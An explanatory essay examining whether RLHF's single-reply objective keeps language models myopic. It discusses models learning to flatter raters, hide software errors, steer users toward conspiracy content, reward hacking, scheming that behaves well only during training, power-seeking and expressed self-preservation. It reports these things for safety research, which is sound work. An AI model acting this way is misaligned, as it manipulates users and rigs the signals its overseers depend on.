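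The remedies have little to do with the horizon. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would recognise every short log as a hidden failure and score it −5. Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic, so they tried building the evaluator's actual beliefs into the reward learning. This led to the truly best policy in three of four tests. It failed in the case from the table because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons couldn't show how much the evaluator valued success with suppression and success without it.

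### Influence within one decision

A contextual bandit can involve influence even though its actions don't affect later situations, because an action can have effects before it is rewarded. Everitt and colleagues restrict their formal analysis to a single decision, a setting they describe as adequate for contextual bandits. Their recommender chooses posts only once, yet it can gain clicks from that choice by changing the user's opinions, so the instrumental control incentive arises without a second decision.

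RLHF has the same structure if we replace the posts with the reply, the opinions with the rater's cognitive state, and the clicks with the score. The horizon is already as short as it can be, so shortening it can't break this chain. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) also contains a one-step case. Carroll and colleagues cite this case and Everitt's as evidence that incentives to influence can arise with a horizon of 1.

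### Annotators and users

When companies pay annotators to compare replies, the people scoring the model are not the users it will later talk to. Carroll and colleagues note that the direct incentive is then to influence the annotator, not anyone in the conversation being rated. Users are affected through transfer, because the model carries the habits that won annotators over into its conversations with everyone else.

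How well an influence transfers between annotators and users depends on how it works. A confident tone may impress both, but gushing over a poem in the prompt flatters the poet, not the annotator. The annotator may still reward the praise if they think a good assistant should be encouraging. The prompt contains no information about the annotator, so the policy can't adapt to a particular one and can only learn what raises scores on average. Carroll and colleagues think this is enough for training to find influence that works.

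When users give the ratings, the rater and the user are the same person. A compliment then reaches whoever gives the score, and the conversation so far may reveal that person's opinions, hopes and mood. Training can then reward a reply for suiting the person who rates it, which makes sycophancy much easier to learn. A reply can also still leave out information. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT users who rate answers without seeing the web pages that the system consulted, and point out that OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to train on such feedback. Unlike annotators, users know their own circumstances and may notice advice that doesn't fit. But they often find out that advice was bad only after following it, when they may already have clicked the thumbs-up.

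### Three replies to the objection

Defenders of the myopic view can correctly answer that no person reads the replies during reinforcement learning. A frozen reward model scores them, and the policy can't influence it. This matters because the policy can't discover new human weaknesses by experimenting on people.

But the reward model's parameters come from judgements that people made after reading the replies. Suppose a reply deserves a score of $q$ on its merits, and its effect on the rater adds $b$. The comparisons reflect only the total, so an accurate reward model learns $q + b$ and still includes $b$ after it is frozen. In the software example, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors even though no evaluator is present during reinforcement learning. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate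 reward model.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for their recommender, rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's real opinions then no longer affects the reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that whether this works depends on how the developers obtained the user model. Under one plausible interpretation, the system still adapts its recommendations to how they influence people. This could happen if the developers trained the user model on clicks that people made after the posts had affected them. RLHF is in that position because raters score each reply after reading it. A frozen reward model does restrict influence to forms that resemble something in its training data. A new kind of persuasion would earn no extra reward if the reward model failed to recognise it, however well it worked on people.

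Another counterargument is that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. Suppose that the reference model flatters the user in 5% of its replies to some prompt, and that flattery adds 1 point to the reward of otherwise equally good replies. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. It therefore flatters in 8% of replies with $\beta = 2$, 28% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. The values that worked best for InstructGPT were lower still. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but a penalty weak enough to let the model learn useful behavior also permits a lot of flattery.

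The penalty works better against unusual tactics. If the reference model would produce an elaborate manipulation once in a billion replies, a one-point advantage at $\beta = 0.5$ raises that to less than once in a hundred million. Compliments, agreement and a confident tone are common in ordinary writing, so the model can produce more of them without incurring much penalty. The penalty also pulls the policy back towards the reference model's habits, even when they include flattery.

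The last objection to this view is that one message can do far less to a person than a long campaign. It can't build up dependence over months or slowly separate someone from their friends, and a one-turn objective doesn't reward starting to. Bob's instant conversion is unrealistic in this respect. But winning a comparison takes very little influence, and the effect only has to last until the rater chooses. If two replies are equally good but flattery gives one a 0.4-point advantage, the rater will choose that one about 60% of the time.

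Small effects may also add up once the model is in use. A user who hears twenty times that their theory is brilliant may become more convinced than any single reply could make them. The model learned to give such compliments because each one scores well immediately under the one-step objective. The user's growing conviction is a side effect that no training update gave credit for.

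## The view that training in practice reaches beyond one reply

The myopic argument applies to a single run of reinforcement learning with stored prompts and a frozen reward model. Chatbot developers rarely stop after one run. They collect feedback on the current version, train a new one, compare the two on real users and release whichever does better. A reply's later effects can influence this process even if no gradient update gives credit for them. They may already be part of the score, shape the data for the next round or determine which version is released. Researchers now also train models on whole conversations, which makes the objective explicitly multi-turn.

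### A score that already contains the future

A recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted score may not be myopic, even though it never plans a sequence of actions, because the score may cover a long stretch of time. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos by their effect on watch time over the whole session. Session length depends partly on what the system recommends later. They argue that such a system ends up optimising the whole session if its developers keep retraining it.

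Their argument uses the action value, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{H-1} R_k \;\Big|\; s_t = s,\; a_t = a\Big]$$

This is the average total reward, from step $t$ to the end, of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following policy $\pi$ after that. The developers train a network $\hat{Q}$ to predict the long-term metric, deploy a policy that picks the action with the highest prediction, record what users do, and retrain $\hat{Q}$ on the records. Then they repeat the cycle.

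Each cycle carries out both parts of policy iteration, a textbook method for finding the best long-term policy. Retraining estimates $Q^\pi$ for the policy now in use (policy evaluation), and picking the highest-scoring action produces a new policy (policy improvement). The new policy can't be worse than the old one. If the system takes the new action once and then returns to the old policy, the expected total can't fall, because that action had the highest $Q^\pi$. The same reasoning applies at every later step. When no change of action raises the total, the policy is optimal over the full length of the metric. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender is the longest horizon in the metrics it optimises. They found that some practitioners already knew this, but Carroll and colleagues knew of no published version of the argument.

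Bob's case shows what the cycle can lead to. Suppose each user has three turns left, and the score is the sum of his ratings over those turns, each given from his state at the time. Most users arrive as natural Bob, but a few arrive as conspiracy theorists. The first version of the system does nothing, except in occasional random trials of the other action, which reveal what it leads to.

| Total over three turns | Round 1: the system does nothing afterwards | Round 2: it follows the round 1 policy afterwards |
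|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, do nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Natural Bob, show conspiracy content | −190 | 100 |
| Conspiracy theorist, do nothing | −80 | −80 |
| Conspiracy theorist, show conspiracy content | 10 | 300 |

In round 1, converting natural Bob immediately scores −100. He then wants conspiracy content and doesn't get it, which scores another −100, and on the last turn he is back to normal and gives a 10. The total is −190, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, so the system leaves him alone. If users arrive as conspiracy theorists, it learns to keep showing them conspiracy content, since 10 is better than −80. The same choices are best with one or two turns left. The system behaves exactly like the myopic recommender, and testing it on ordinary users would reveal no problem.

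However, a newly converted Bob would now get the content he wants, because the system has learned how to satisfy conspiracy theorists from the few users who already were ones when they arrived. In round 2, converting him still gives a reward of −100 on the first turn, but it now gives 100 on each of the other two. The total is 100, compared with 30 without conversion, so the system begins to convert natural Bobs. Further rounds change nothing, because this is already the best plan over three turns.

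Retraining has this effect because the long-term metric lets the system find the strategy. If the score were only the immediate rating, retraining wouldn't lead the system there, since natural Bob would reject conspiracy content in every round.

A reward model could play the same role in RLHF if developers trained it to predict the user's total ratings for the rest of the conversation. The formula for the single-turn update, $\nabla J_1$, would stay the same, but $R(x,y)$ would now include the predicted later rewards. If the predictions were accurate and the prompts came from the current model's own conversations, the update would on average point in essentially the same direction as the multi-turn gradient $\nabla J_K$. The code could still generate one reply per episode, so we can't infer the objective's horizon from the length of the training episode.

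Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate long-term predictions are hard to obtain, that users and content keep changing for reasons unrelated to the system, and that real recommenders filter and reorder their choices to add variety. When they wrote, no one had studied how much these complications weaken the effect. The argument also requires the system to experiment somewhat, because a system that never shows conspiracy content to natural Bob collects no evidence that doing so has become profitable.

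The prediction problem is probably worst for a metric like retention. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) reports that a new recommender of conversation starters raised users' active days by 0.04% in a live test on a large app, and calls this highly significant for an app of that size. If replacing a whole recommender changes retention so little, a network will struggle to learn what one reply contributes. Watch time or ratings within a single session are easier to connect to particular actions, so policy iteration is more plausible over minutes than over months.

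### Data that the model helped to write

Repeated retraining can still cause trouble when the score is immediate. Suppose a system can't tell the two kinds of Bob apart, so its reward model learns their average rating. If a share $p$ of users are conspiracy theorists, showing conspiracy content scores $200p - 100$ on average and doing nothing scores $10 - 110p$. Once $p$ exceeds about 35%, the next version shows it to everybody. Everybody then becomes a conspiracy theorist, and the next batch of ratings seems to confirm the choice.

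This is a feedback loop, but training gives the system no incentive to start it. No update rewarded a version for pushing $p$ past 35%, and a system that began at 10% would leave natural users alone. But if $p$ rises for some other reason, such as natural Bobs leaving the service, retraining makes the change permanent.

The model can also affect its next reward model without changing anyone. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that developers usually build comparison data from the model's own replies. A comparison records which reply the rater preferred but not why. If the model's better replies share an irrelevant trait, raters will choose replies with that trait, and the reward model may learn to reward it.

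To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with good replies that mentioned "AI" about half the time, and with poor replies that didn't the rest of the time. GPT-4.1, in place of human annotators, ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best reply with the worst. In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred reply mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected reply did. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36.05% and 1.31%.

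When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1, the rater, ranked the one without the keyword "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of such pairs. After reinforcement learning with PPO, the share of replies containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%, and direct preference optimization had the same result. The replies here do not have the effect on the rater that $b$ stood for earlier, but the reward model still adds a bonus for the keyword because it usually appears in better replies.

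Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers made the biased replies only slightly better than the unbiased ones, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 replies raised the bias rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they made the two about equally good, the rate didn't rise. The effect also appeared with nine more worrying traits, including promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, sexist claims and talk of self-preservation. A reward model trained on the contaminated comparisons also passed the keyword on to models that had never learned the pattern, though less strongly. The keyword's rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another.

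Collecting new comparisons eventually helped. By the fifth round, nearly all the added replies contained the keyword, so the comparisons provided less information about it and the bias grew much more slowly. Quality also improved more slowly in that round. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, which they also couldn't avoid by using three specialised kinds of reward model.

The results show that a model's outputs can determine what its successor gets rewarded for, which breaks the assumption that the reward is independent of the policy. They are weaker evidence about influence on users. The researchers deliberately built in the link between quality and bias, and they say that whether it arises in ordinary training "remains an open question". No training step taught the model to create this link for the sake of future reward. The work therefore shows how an existing habit, possibly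 including flattery, can grow, but it doesn't show that RLHF gives a model a reason to plan for the next round of training.

Repeated rounds can also weaken the KL penalty. Hahm and colleagues restarted from the initial model each time, so the penalty kept the same reference. If developers instead start each round from the latest model and use it as the new reference, the policy can move the same distance again. In the earlier example, the model flatters in 5% of its replies, flattery earns a one-point bonus, and $\beta = 2$. Each such round multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{1/2}$, so the optimum is 8% after one round and 39% after five.

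Companies train language models on the reactions of their own users. OpenAI did so for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that optimises a model for the predicted probability that a user will leave a "Love" reaction on a message. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight on this signal raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone, and the heavily weighted version also showed reward hacking, exploiting flaws in the score. The reward is still for a single message, so this isn't a multi-turn objective. But the rater is now the user, and users who have grown used to a bubbly assistant will supply the reactions for any later round of training.

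*AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests search queries on the homepage of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, and learns from users' clicks through daily reinforcement learning updates. In a ten-day test, the daily updates raised the click rate. With updates this frequent, yesterday's suggestions may already have affected the people whose clicks train today's version. Taobao's system doesn't hold conversations, but its training method would also work for a chatbot.

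### Choosing between versions

Even if training within each run is perfectly myopic, a person or program still has to choose which run to keep. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this choice can bring back long-term incentives. They put myopic learners in environments where accepting less reward now would lead to more reward later, then added an outer loop that compared the learners and copied the successful ones.

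In one of these environments, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately but loses a full point on the next step. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate gain should affect what a learner does, so it should defect. Cooperation is therefore a sign that the long-term incentive has influenced the learner. Cooperating stands for any action that gives up immediate reward to improve future conditions, including making users easier to please.

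Ordinary myopic learners trained with REINFORCE defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then kept the reward the same but added population-based training, a way of choosing between many learners running in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though each still had a discount factor of zero.

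A second environment gave the same result for ordinary prediction. The learner predicts two random numbers, and its best guess for both is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one, it does worse now but makes the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Learners trained alone almost never did this, but population-based training led them to.

Selection over longer periods explains only part of this. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in a good situation and looks successful. They found support for this in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With $\gamma = 0$ and no outer loop, 10 of 30 runs ended up cooperating most of the time. The learner always defected without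 a specially chosen starting point, so the result shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment. When a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favors the one that made it. Swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of learners trained alone in both test environments, although with 10 learners and comparisons at every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped the Q-learning failures.

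Context swapping had little effect in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic and users visit more often when the site shows them what they like. A small network learned to predict clicks. Adding population-based training made it accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed the audience more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the site develop different audiences that need different recommendations.

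These are toy environments, and the researchers built the possibility of changing users into the simulation. Population-based training also selects more strongly than a company does, because it copies the parameters themselves many times within one training run, whereas developers compare a handful of finished versions. A choice between two chatbots could favour a general trait such as warmth, but it carries far too little information to build a detailed strategy of manipulation.

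Developers do make such choices by long-term results. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes developing conversational models for engagement, reports live tests of every model update and every promising change to the training recipe. The main measures are how many people engage with the model during the test period and how much. *AIGQ* reports a 3.73% increase in seven-day retention, and *Bridging Passive and Active* uses active days as a measure. Live tests can detect tiny effects because they average over many users. Developers can therefore choose which version to release based on a change in retention that is far too small to train on reply by reply.

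These tests do almost the reverse of context swapping. Users stay with one version throughout, so that version's result benefits from any effect it has had on them. Moving people between versions every day would remove this advantage, but then nobody could tell which version had brought them back. Higher retention doesn't prove manipulation, because people also return to products they find useful, and a retention test can't separate the two reasons.

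### Training on whole conversations

Developers can also give up the one-turn objective altogether and restore the missing term directly, by training on conversations of several turns. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues described a form of this that used real users' ratings of every reply and said that it was "not currently known to be common practice". They considered three ways to do it, each of which rewards a different kind of influence:

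- A user rates every reply, and training maximises the sum. This resembles real-time reward, under which it pays to convert Bob from a horizon of 3 upwards.
- A user gives one rating at the end of the conversation. This resembles final reward, so any influence that leaves the user satisfied pays off.
- Developers learn what a person wants at the outset and then train on long simulated conversations with those wants held fixed. This resembles scoring everything by the person's initial state.

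Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger of the third method with the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If Charlie approves of unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn his preferences, the chatbot scores highest by encouraging those patterns for as long as it talks to him, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this reward lock-in. A longer horizon makes it worse because the system can then act to prevent a change of mind that would lower its future score.

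Since then, researchers have published working methods for multi-turn training, mostly with simulated users. In *MIMESIS* (2026), one language model learns to imitate users and is then frozen, and a second model, the agent, trains by talking to it. The agent has several complete conversations with the simulator for each task, and rewards for completing the task determine which of its replies become more likely. The training follows UserRL (Qian et al., 2025), which extended the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm to multi-turn conversations.

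GRPO compares attempts at the same task, much as RLOO compares replies to the same prompt. It usually subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose four conversations receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful conversations get +1 and the others get −1. If every reply in a conversation is given that conversation's +1 or −1, an opening remark that made the user more cooperative gets credit for a success five turns later.

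*MIMESIS* also trains the agent on coaching notes about individual replies, which are written using the simulated user's thoughts and reactions. The agent sees only the public conversation, but its training signal can include how a reply affected the simulated person, which ordinary RLHF never measures. This could help the agent notice that it has confused someone, but it could equally teach the agent which remarks lower a person's resistance, if lowering it helped to complete the task. Which it learns depends on the reward, and rewarding correct completion of the task leaves less room for manipulation than rewarding the user's approval.

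A frozen simulator offers less protection than a frozen reward model. A reward model gives a score and plays no further part, whereas a simulator's next message depends on what the agent has told it. The agent can therefore influence the simulator within a conversation even though the simulator's parameters never change. Whether the same tactics work on people depends on how realistic the simulator is, and researchers are working to improve that realism. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulators to write messages that a judge model can't distinguish from a real user's, and lists training assistants as one purpose. *MUSE* (2026) rewards a simulator for its average realism over a whole conversation. Both papers train only the simulator, but better simulators would make multi-turn training of assistants more practical and any manipulation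 learned there more likely to transfer to real users.

Methods called "bandits" can now have long horizons. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) applies bandit methods at more than one time scale. In its conversation experiment, a higher-level decision determines which policy writes the replies, and simulated users with the personas of a child and an expert talk to the system over several turns. The method achieved the best multi-turn reward for both kinds of user, while each alternative did so for only one.

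Some chatbots now keep notes on a user and add them to later prompts, so a reply today can affect the model's input next month. This memory doesn't by itself extend the training objective beyond one reply, since one-turn training treats the notes like any other part of the prompt. But it lets a model act on what it has learned about someone in earlier conversations, and a score that covered several sessions could reward it for doing so.

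Published methods have changed considerably since 2024, but they don't show how companies train the most widely used chatbots. Those companies seldom disclose whether a model's reward includes later turns or a prediction of them, how often they retrain the reward model on users' reactions, whether training conversations run across sessions, or which measures they use to choose between candidate versions. Without these details, an outsider can't tell from the label "RLHF" how far beyond one reply a model's training reaches.

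## The view that a one-step objective need not produce a one-step thinker

Training adjusts a network until its replies score well, keeping whatever internal process produced them. If foreseeing how a conversation will develop helps a model score well, the model may learn to do so even though each score covers only one reply. Critics who make this point can accept that standard RLHF has a horizon of 1, but they deny that we can infer from this how the trained model reasons.

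### Objective, training and cognition

The word "myopic" is used to describe objectives, training, and a model's reasoning. Myopic training uses a myopic objective, but the process also includes a supervisor, who may think hard about the future when deciding how large each reward should be. A trained model has myopic cognition if its own reasoning considers only immediate results.

Suppose a chess program learns from a grandmaster who gives each move a mark out of ten. Each mark is a separate reward, with no credit passed back from later moves or the result of the game, so the objective and the training are both myopic. But the grandmaster marks a move by where it leads, so the program will score best if it learns to look several moves ahead.

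Myopic cognition wouldn't determine a model's behavior either. *Open Problems in Myopia* gives an example in which two players in a prisoner's dilemma know that their moves may get swapped. Once they allow for this, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0.5 if the other player cooperates, and the values are 0.5 and −1 if the other player defects. Cooperating is better in both cases, so a player who cares only about the present round cooperates, just as a more far-sighted one might.

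### Approval that looks ahead

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against relying on myopic training. He considered a supervisor who scores each action before seeing its results. Since the algorithm doesn't credit an action for its later results, a useful score has to include the supervisor's estimate of them. The model then learns to choose actions for their long-term results, as the supervisor judges them.

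RLHF can favour replies that raters expect to change users over several weeks, even though each episode ends with the reply, because raters can reward a reply for the habits they expect it to build. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to solve an algebra problem. One reply gives the full solution, and another gives a hint and asks the student to try the next step. A rater who considers only this exchange might score them 6 and 4. A second rater adds 3 points to the hint because she expects it to teach the student to work alone, so the hint scores higher, 7 to 6. She could also add points to a reply that invites the student back every evening, if she thought daily use would do him good.

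Her score depends on what she expects to happen, so if hints in fact drive students away, the reply keeps its 7 points until she finds out. The score also leaves out the student's own later ratings, so the term missing from the one-turn gradient is still absent. Training rewards the model for building habits that raters approve of, but it rewards making users easier to please next month only if raters approve of that too.

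RLHF is partly meant to use raters who think ahead. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, by someone who worked on the method from 2017 to 2020, starts from the idea that people should evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith gives the example of training a model to be harmless. The training may use short episodes, but the company wants the model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. *MONA* (2025) deliberately combines one-step training with far-sighted approval.

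Ngo also gave the point a mathematical form. Write $M(s,a)$ for the supervisor's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$. Whatever numbers the supervisor chooses, they are the best achievable long-run totals (the optimal action values) under some ordinary reward function, namely

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Bob's case shows how this works. Let the interaction go on forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, and let each reward be Bob's score from his state at the time. These are the best long-run totals after each action:

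| Bob's present state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 730 | 800 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 620 | 1000 |

If a supervisor gives these totals as immediate approval, a system with a horizon of 1 will convert natural Bob, because 800 is more than 730. The formula recovers the original scores: $800 - 0.9 \times 1000 = -100$ for the conspiracy content, and $730 - 0.9 \times 800 = 10$ for doing nothing. A system that does well under either kind of training has to estimate the same totals, so Ngo sees no reason to expect less planning from a system trained one step at a time.

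The equivalence does not show that training on approval produces a model that plans ahead. If a supervisor assigned approval at random, the formula would also convert those scores into a long-run reward, but nobody would expect them to produce a planner. Whether the model learns to plan depends largely on how the supervisor chooses the scores. A rater who only checks whether a reply is polite and correct gives the model much less reason to think ahead than the grandmaster does.

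The equivalence also fails if the system can interfere with its own training. If tampering raises the reward at certain steps, a long-horizon learner gains by steering towards those steps, while a myopic one learns to tamper only when it is already at one. Ngo accepted this difference but thought it would rarely matter, because a system is unlikely to stumble on a way to rewrite its training code.

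### Manipulating a supervisor who looks ahead

Ngo argued that myopic training doesn't prevent manipulation either, at least if the resulting systems are to do long tasks well. He imagined a model that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. Its developers hope a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone, but the model has planned a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. To judge whether the first paragraph is a good start, the supervisor has to predict and read the paragraphs that will follow, including the propaganda, which sways her to score the first paragraph a little higher. Training then reinforces the planning that produced it.

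A supervisor might avoid this by predicting the rest only in outline. Ngo replied that she then couldn't reward any plan that depends on the details. To approve of a particular bolt months before a rocket is finished, she must foresee how it will fit. He thought her predictions were unlikely to be good enough for engineering but too vague to reproduce persuasive writing.

This argument has little force against ordinary RLHF. A rater comparing two answers about a tax form doesn't imagine the next twenty turns of the conversation, and any manipulation she encounters is in the answers themselves. Ngo's example matters more for future systems whose supervisors use simulations or other models to predict an action's consequences.

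The danger also arises in a simpler setup, closer to current practice, where developers can let a rater read a whole conversation and then score each reply separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia", because the algorithm still treats each score as immediate even though the rater has seen what came next. If ten replies together persuade her that the conversation went very well, she may give all ten higher scores, including an early one that only won her trust. The early reply then earns the kind of reward a multi-turn objective would have given it, even though every reply has its own score.

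### Shah's defence of approval

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with Ngo that supervisors have a harder job if they must work out consequences themselves instead of leaving that to the system. He also agreed that perfect approval can be converted into perfect reward, at least when there are few possible actions, and that myopic training probably doesn't lead to myopic cognition. He had never considered myopic cognition one of the major benefits of myopic training.

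He argued for approval on the grounds that small errors in a long-run reward can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring outcome, whereas small errors in approval are unlikely to. Under most simple reward functions, a capable system does better if it gains resources and avoids being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. Approval doesn't favour these steps unless the supervisor approves of them. Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which a system learned to drive in circles for points, something a person judging each action would never have approved.

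Ngo answered with the example of a system that collects berries. If the supervisor approves of whatever she expects to yield more berries, the system again learns to seek power, because power yields berries. Shah replied that she would disapprove when she saw it trying to take over the world. Ngo said that a supervisor using a reward function could penalise the same behavior if she noticed it equally well. By then they agreed that they differed on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they often can, since people reject many acts without calculating the outcome. He also expected the supervisor to be more capable than the system, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and conceded that approval may have little advantage if she isn't.

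Shah also answered the complaint that supervisors can't see the future. Nobody can wait a hundred years to reward an action, so someone has to predict its long-term effects, and he would rather the supervisor do it than a system whose judgement nobody yet trusts. Converting the supervisor's approval into a long-run reward would also waste effort, since the system would have to work out again which actions deserved the credit.

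For chatbots, Shah's defence seems strongest against elaborate manipulation and weakest against ordinary flattery. Raters can easily see that something is wrong with a reply telling a lonely user to stop seeing his friends, so a plan that needs such a reply will lose points at that step, while a compliment looks harmless every time. One participant in the discussion argued that many separate approvals would have to fit together by chance to produce a dangerous policy. Ngo objected that the approvals aren't independent, because one supervisor applies the same standard to all of them. If raters overvalue warmth, they do so at every turn. That makes a sycophantic model likely, but it isn't enough to produce one that plans.

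### Hubinger's exception for imitation

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued that Ngo's case doesn't cover imitation. Suppose a model is trained to give the answer a supervisor would have given, and is scored only on how closely its answer matches hers. She may consider long-term consequences when she writes her answer, but nobody evaluates the consequences of the model's answer, so the model can't raise its score by manipulating anyone. Hubinger had in mind imitative amplification, in which the model learns to imitate a supervisor who answers with help from copies of the model. Ngo accepted the reasoning but doubted that such systems would be competitive with those trained in other ways.

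It is less clear that imitation produces myopic cognition. If the supervisor pursues some goal, a system trained to imitate her might predict at each step what she would do, or it might pursue the goal itself, and both approaches could earn nearly the same score. Hubinger thought the two would differ in small ways. For instance, only the first would copy the supervisor's odd habits. He also cared more about myopic cognition than about myopic training, and found it plausible that non-myopic training could produce myopic cognition.

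Hubinger's exception covers the supervised fine-tuning stage of RLHF if people wrote the examples without regard to what the model would do. It does not cover the reinforcement learning stage, because the scores there come from people's reactions to the model's own replies.

### Short episodes and long-term goals

Carlsmith studies the more worrying possibility that training on short episodes gives a model goals that extend beyond them. A company that wants an AI system to maximise next year's profit can't run thousands of year-long trials, but it can reward short pieces of work that seem likely to lead to profit. Carlsmith says the model might then come to care about the profit itself, as the company hopes, or only about what its assessors think of its work.

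If the model comes to care about long-term results, the company may have trouble telling which ones. An assessor can judge that a plan looks good for profit in three years without seeing that it would also do great harm to others. A reward given after three years could take the harm into account. Carlsmith concludes that rewarding predicted results is less precise than rewarding actual ones, which makes it easier to instil a goal nobody intended. He also suspects that practice in thinking about the distant future makes a model more likely to acquire goals about it.

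A system can plan for the future without having goals about it. Carlsmith imagines asking a system how to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year, when the system's only goal is to get the reward for its next suggestion. If the user can recognise good suggestions but not invent them, the system's best strategy is to propose steps that really lead to the money. It therefore plans a year ahead even though its goal extends only to the current reply. If it could fool the user, it would offer plans that look good but don't work, which is bad but different from offering plans designed to give the system power.

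A chatbot that helps someone give up smoking may likewise reason about next month's cravings without aiming to affect next month's rating. For far-sighted influence on users, a model would need, besides foresight, a goal that depends on the user's later state and a way to achieve it that training doesn't remove.

The one-step objective still offers some protection because, as Carlsmith points out, training penalises a goal beyond the episode whenever the model gives up reward within the episode to pursue it. A chatbot that irritates raters now to make users dependent later will lose comparisons. Such a goal can survive in two main ways. Pursuing it may not reduce reward within the episode, as when a compliment both pleases the rater and deepens the user's attachment. Or the model may understand that it is in training and behave well until training is over, which Carlsmith calls scheming.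 So Ngo's argument shows that myopic cognition isn't guaranteed, but it gives no reason to think that a model trained on single replies will usually learn to cultivate its users.

### RLHF and next-token prediction

Some researchers think RLHF made language models less myopic. A model can predict existing text one token at a time, whereas RLHF gives early tokens credit for the score of the whole reply. For this reason, Murphy and Megan expect models to look ahead after fine-tuning on whole completions. On a stronger version of the view, a sufficiently capable model would plan each token to have the greatest effect on the human reader.

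Sceptics answer that RLHF and next-token prediction are more alike than this suggests. People write much of the text on the internet to achieve something, so a model that predicts it well already imitates behavior aimed at consequences. On this account, RLHF trains the model to predict the token that would come next in a high-scoring reply, and makes the tokens in poor replies less likely. If human players of some game always made the same mistake, reinforcement learning could find the better move, but an ordinary predictor might also produce it if its prompt included the fact that the player won. The sceptics still accept that RLHF will eventually produce systems that try to fool raters.

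They seem right that this contrast is little evidence about long-term aims. A model could look ahead expertly to the end of a reply without caring about the next turn. Either kind of training carries the risk that a model behaves well now to serve some distant goal, and neither rewards that goal directly.

### Testing models for concern about later results

In an early approach to the question, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models large sets of questions before and after RLHF in 2022. A sceptic in the debate over RLHF pointed out that the trained models seemed about as myopic as ordinary ones, although they expressed a stronger wish to survive. The same questionnaires showed larger shifts towards liberalism, agreeableness and Confucianism. Such answers probably reflect what raters liked to read, so they are poor evidence of how a model makes decisions. They also come from models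 far less capable than today's.

Murphy and Megan instead looked for signs of anticipation in the choices models make. In late 2022 they asked OpenAI's models to choose at random between option A and option B, where one option was abusive or false and the other was friendly. The letters themselves are harmless, so a model that avoided the letter of the abusive or false option might be anticipating the words that would follow. Across 1,088 such prompts, three of four InstructGPT models leaned clearly away from that option, while the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. On 1,122 control prompts, where both options were of the same kind, the InstructGPT models also showed little preference.

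The experimenters then realised that a myopic model could do the same if it had learned to avoid a letter that appears next to abusive text. They also learned that most of the InstructGPT models in the test hadn't gone through RLHF. OpenAI had trained them to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that raters had given the top score. And the test concerned foresight within one reply, so even a clear positive result wouldn't have shown that a model takes later turns into account.

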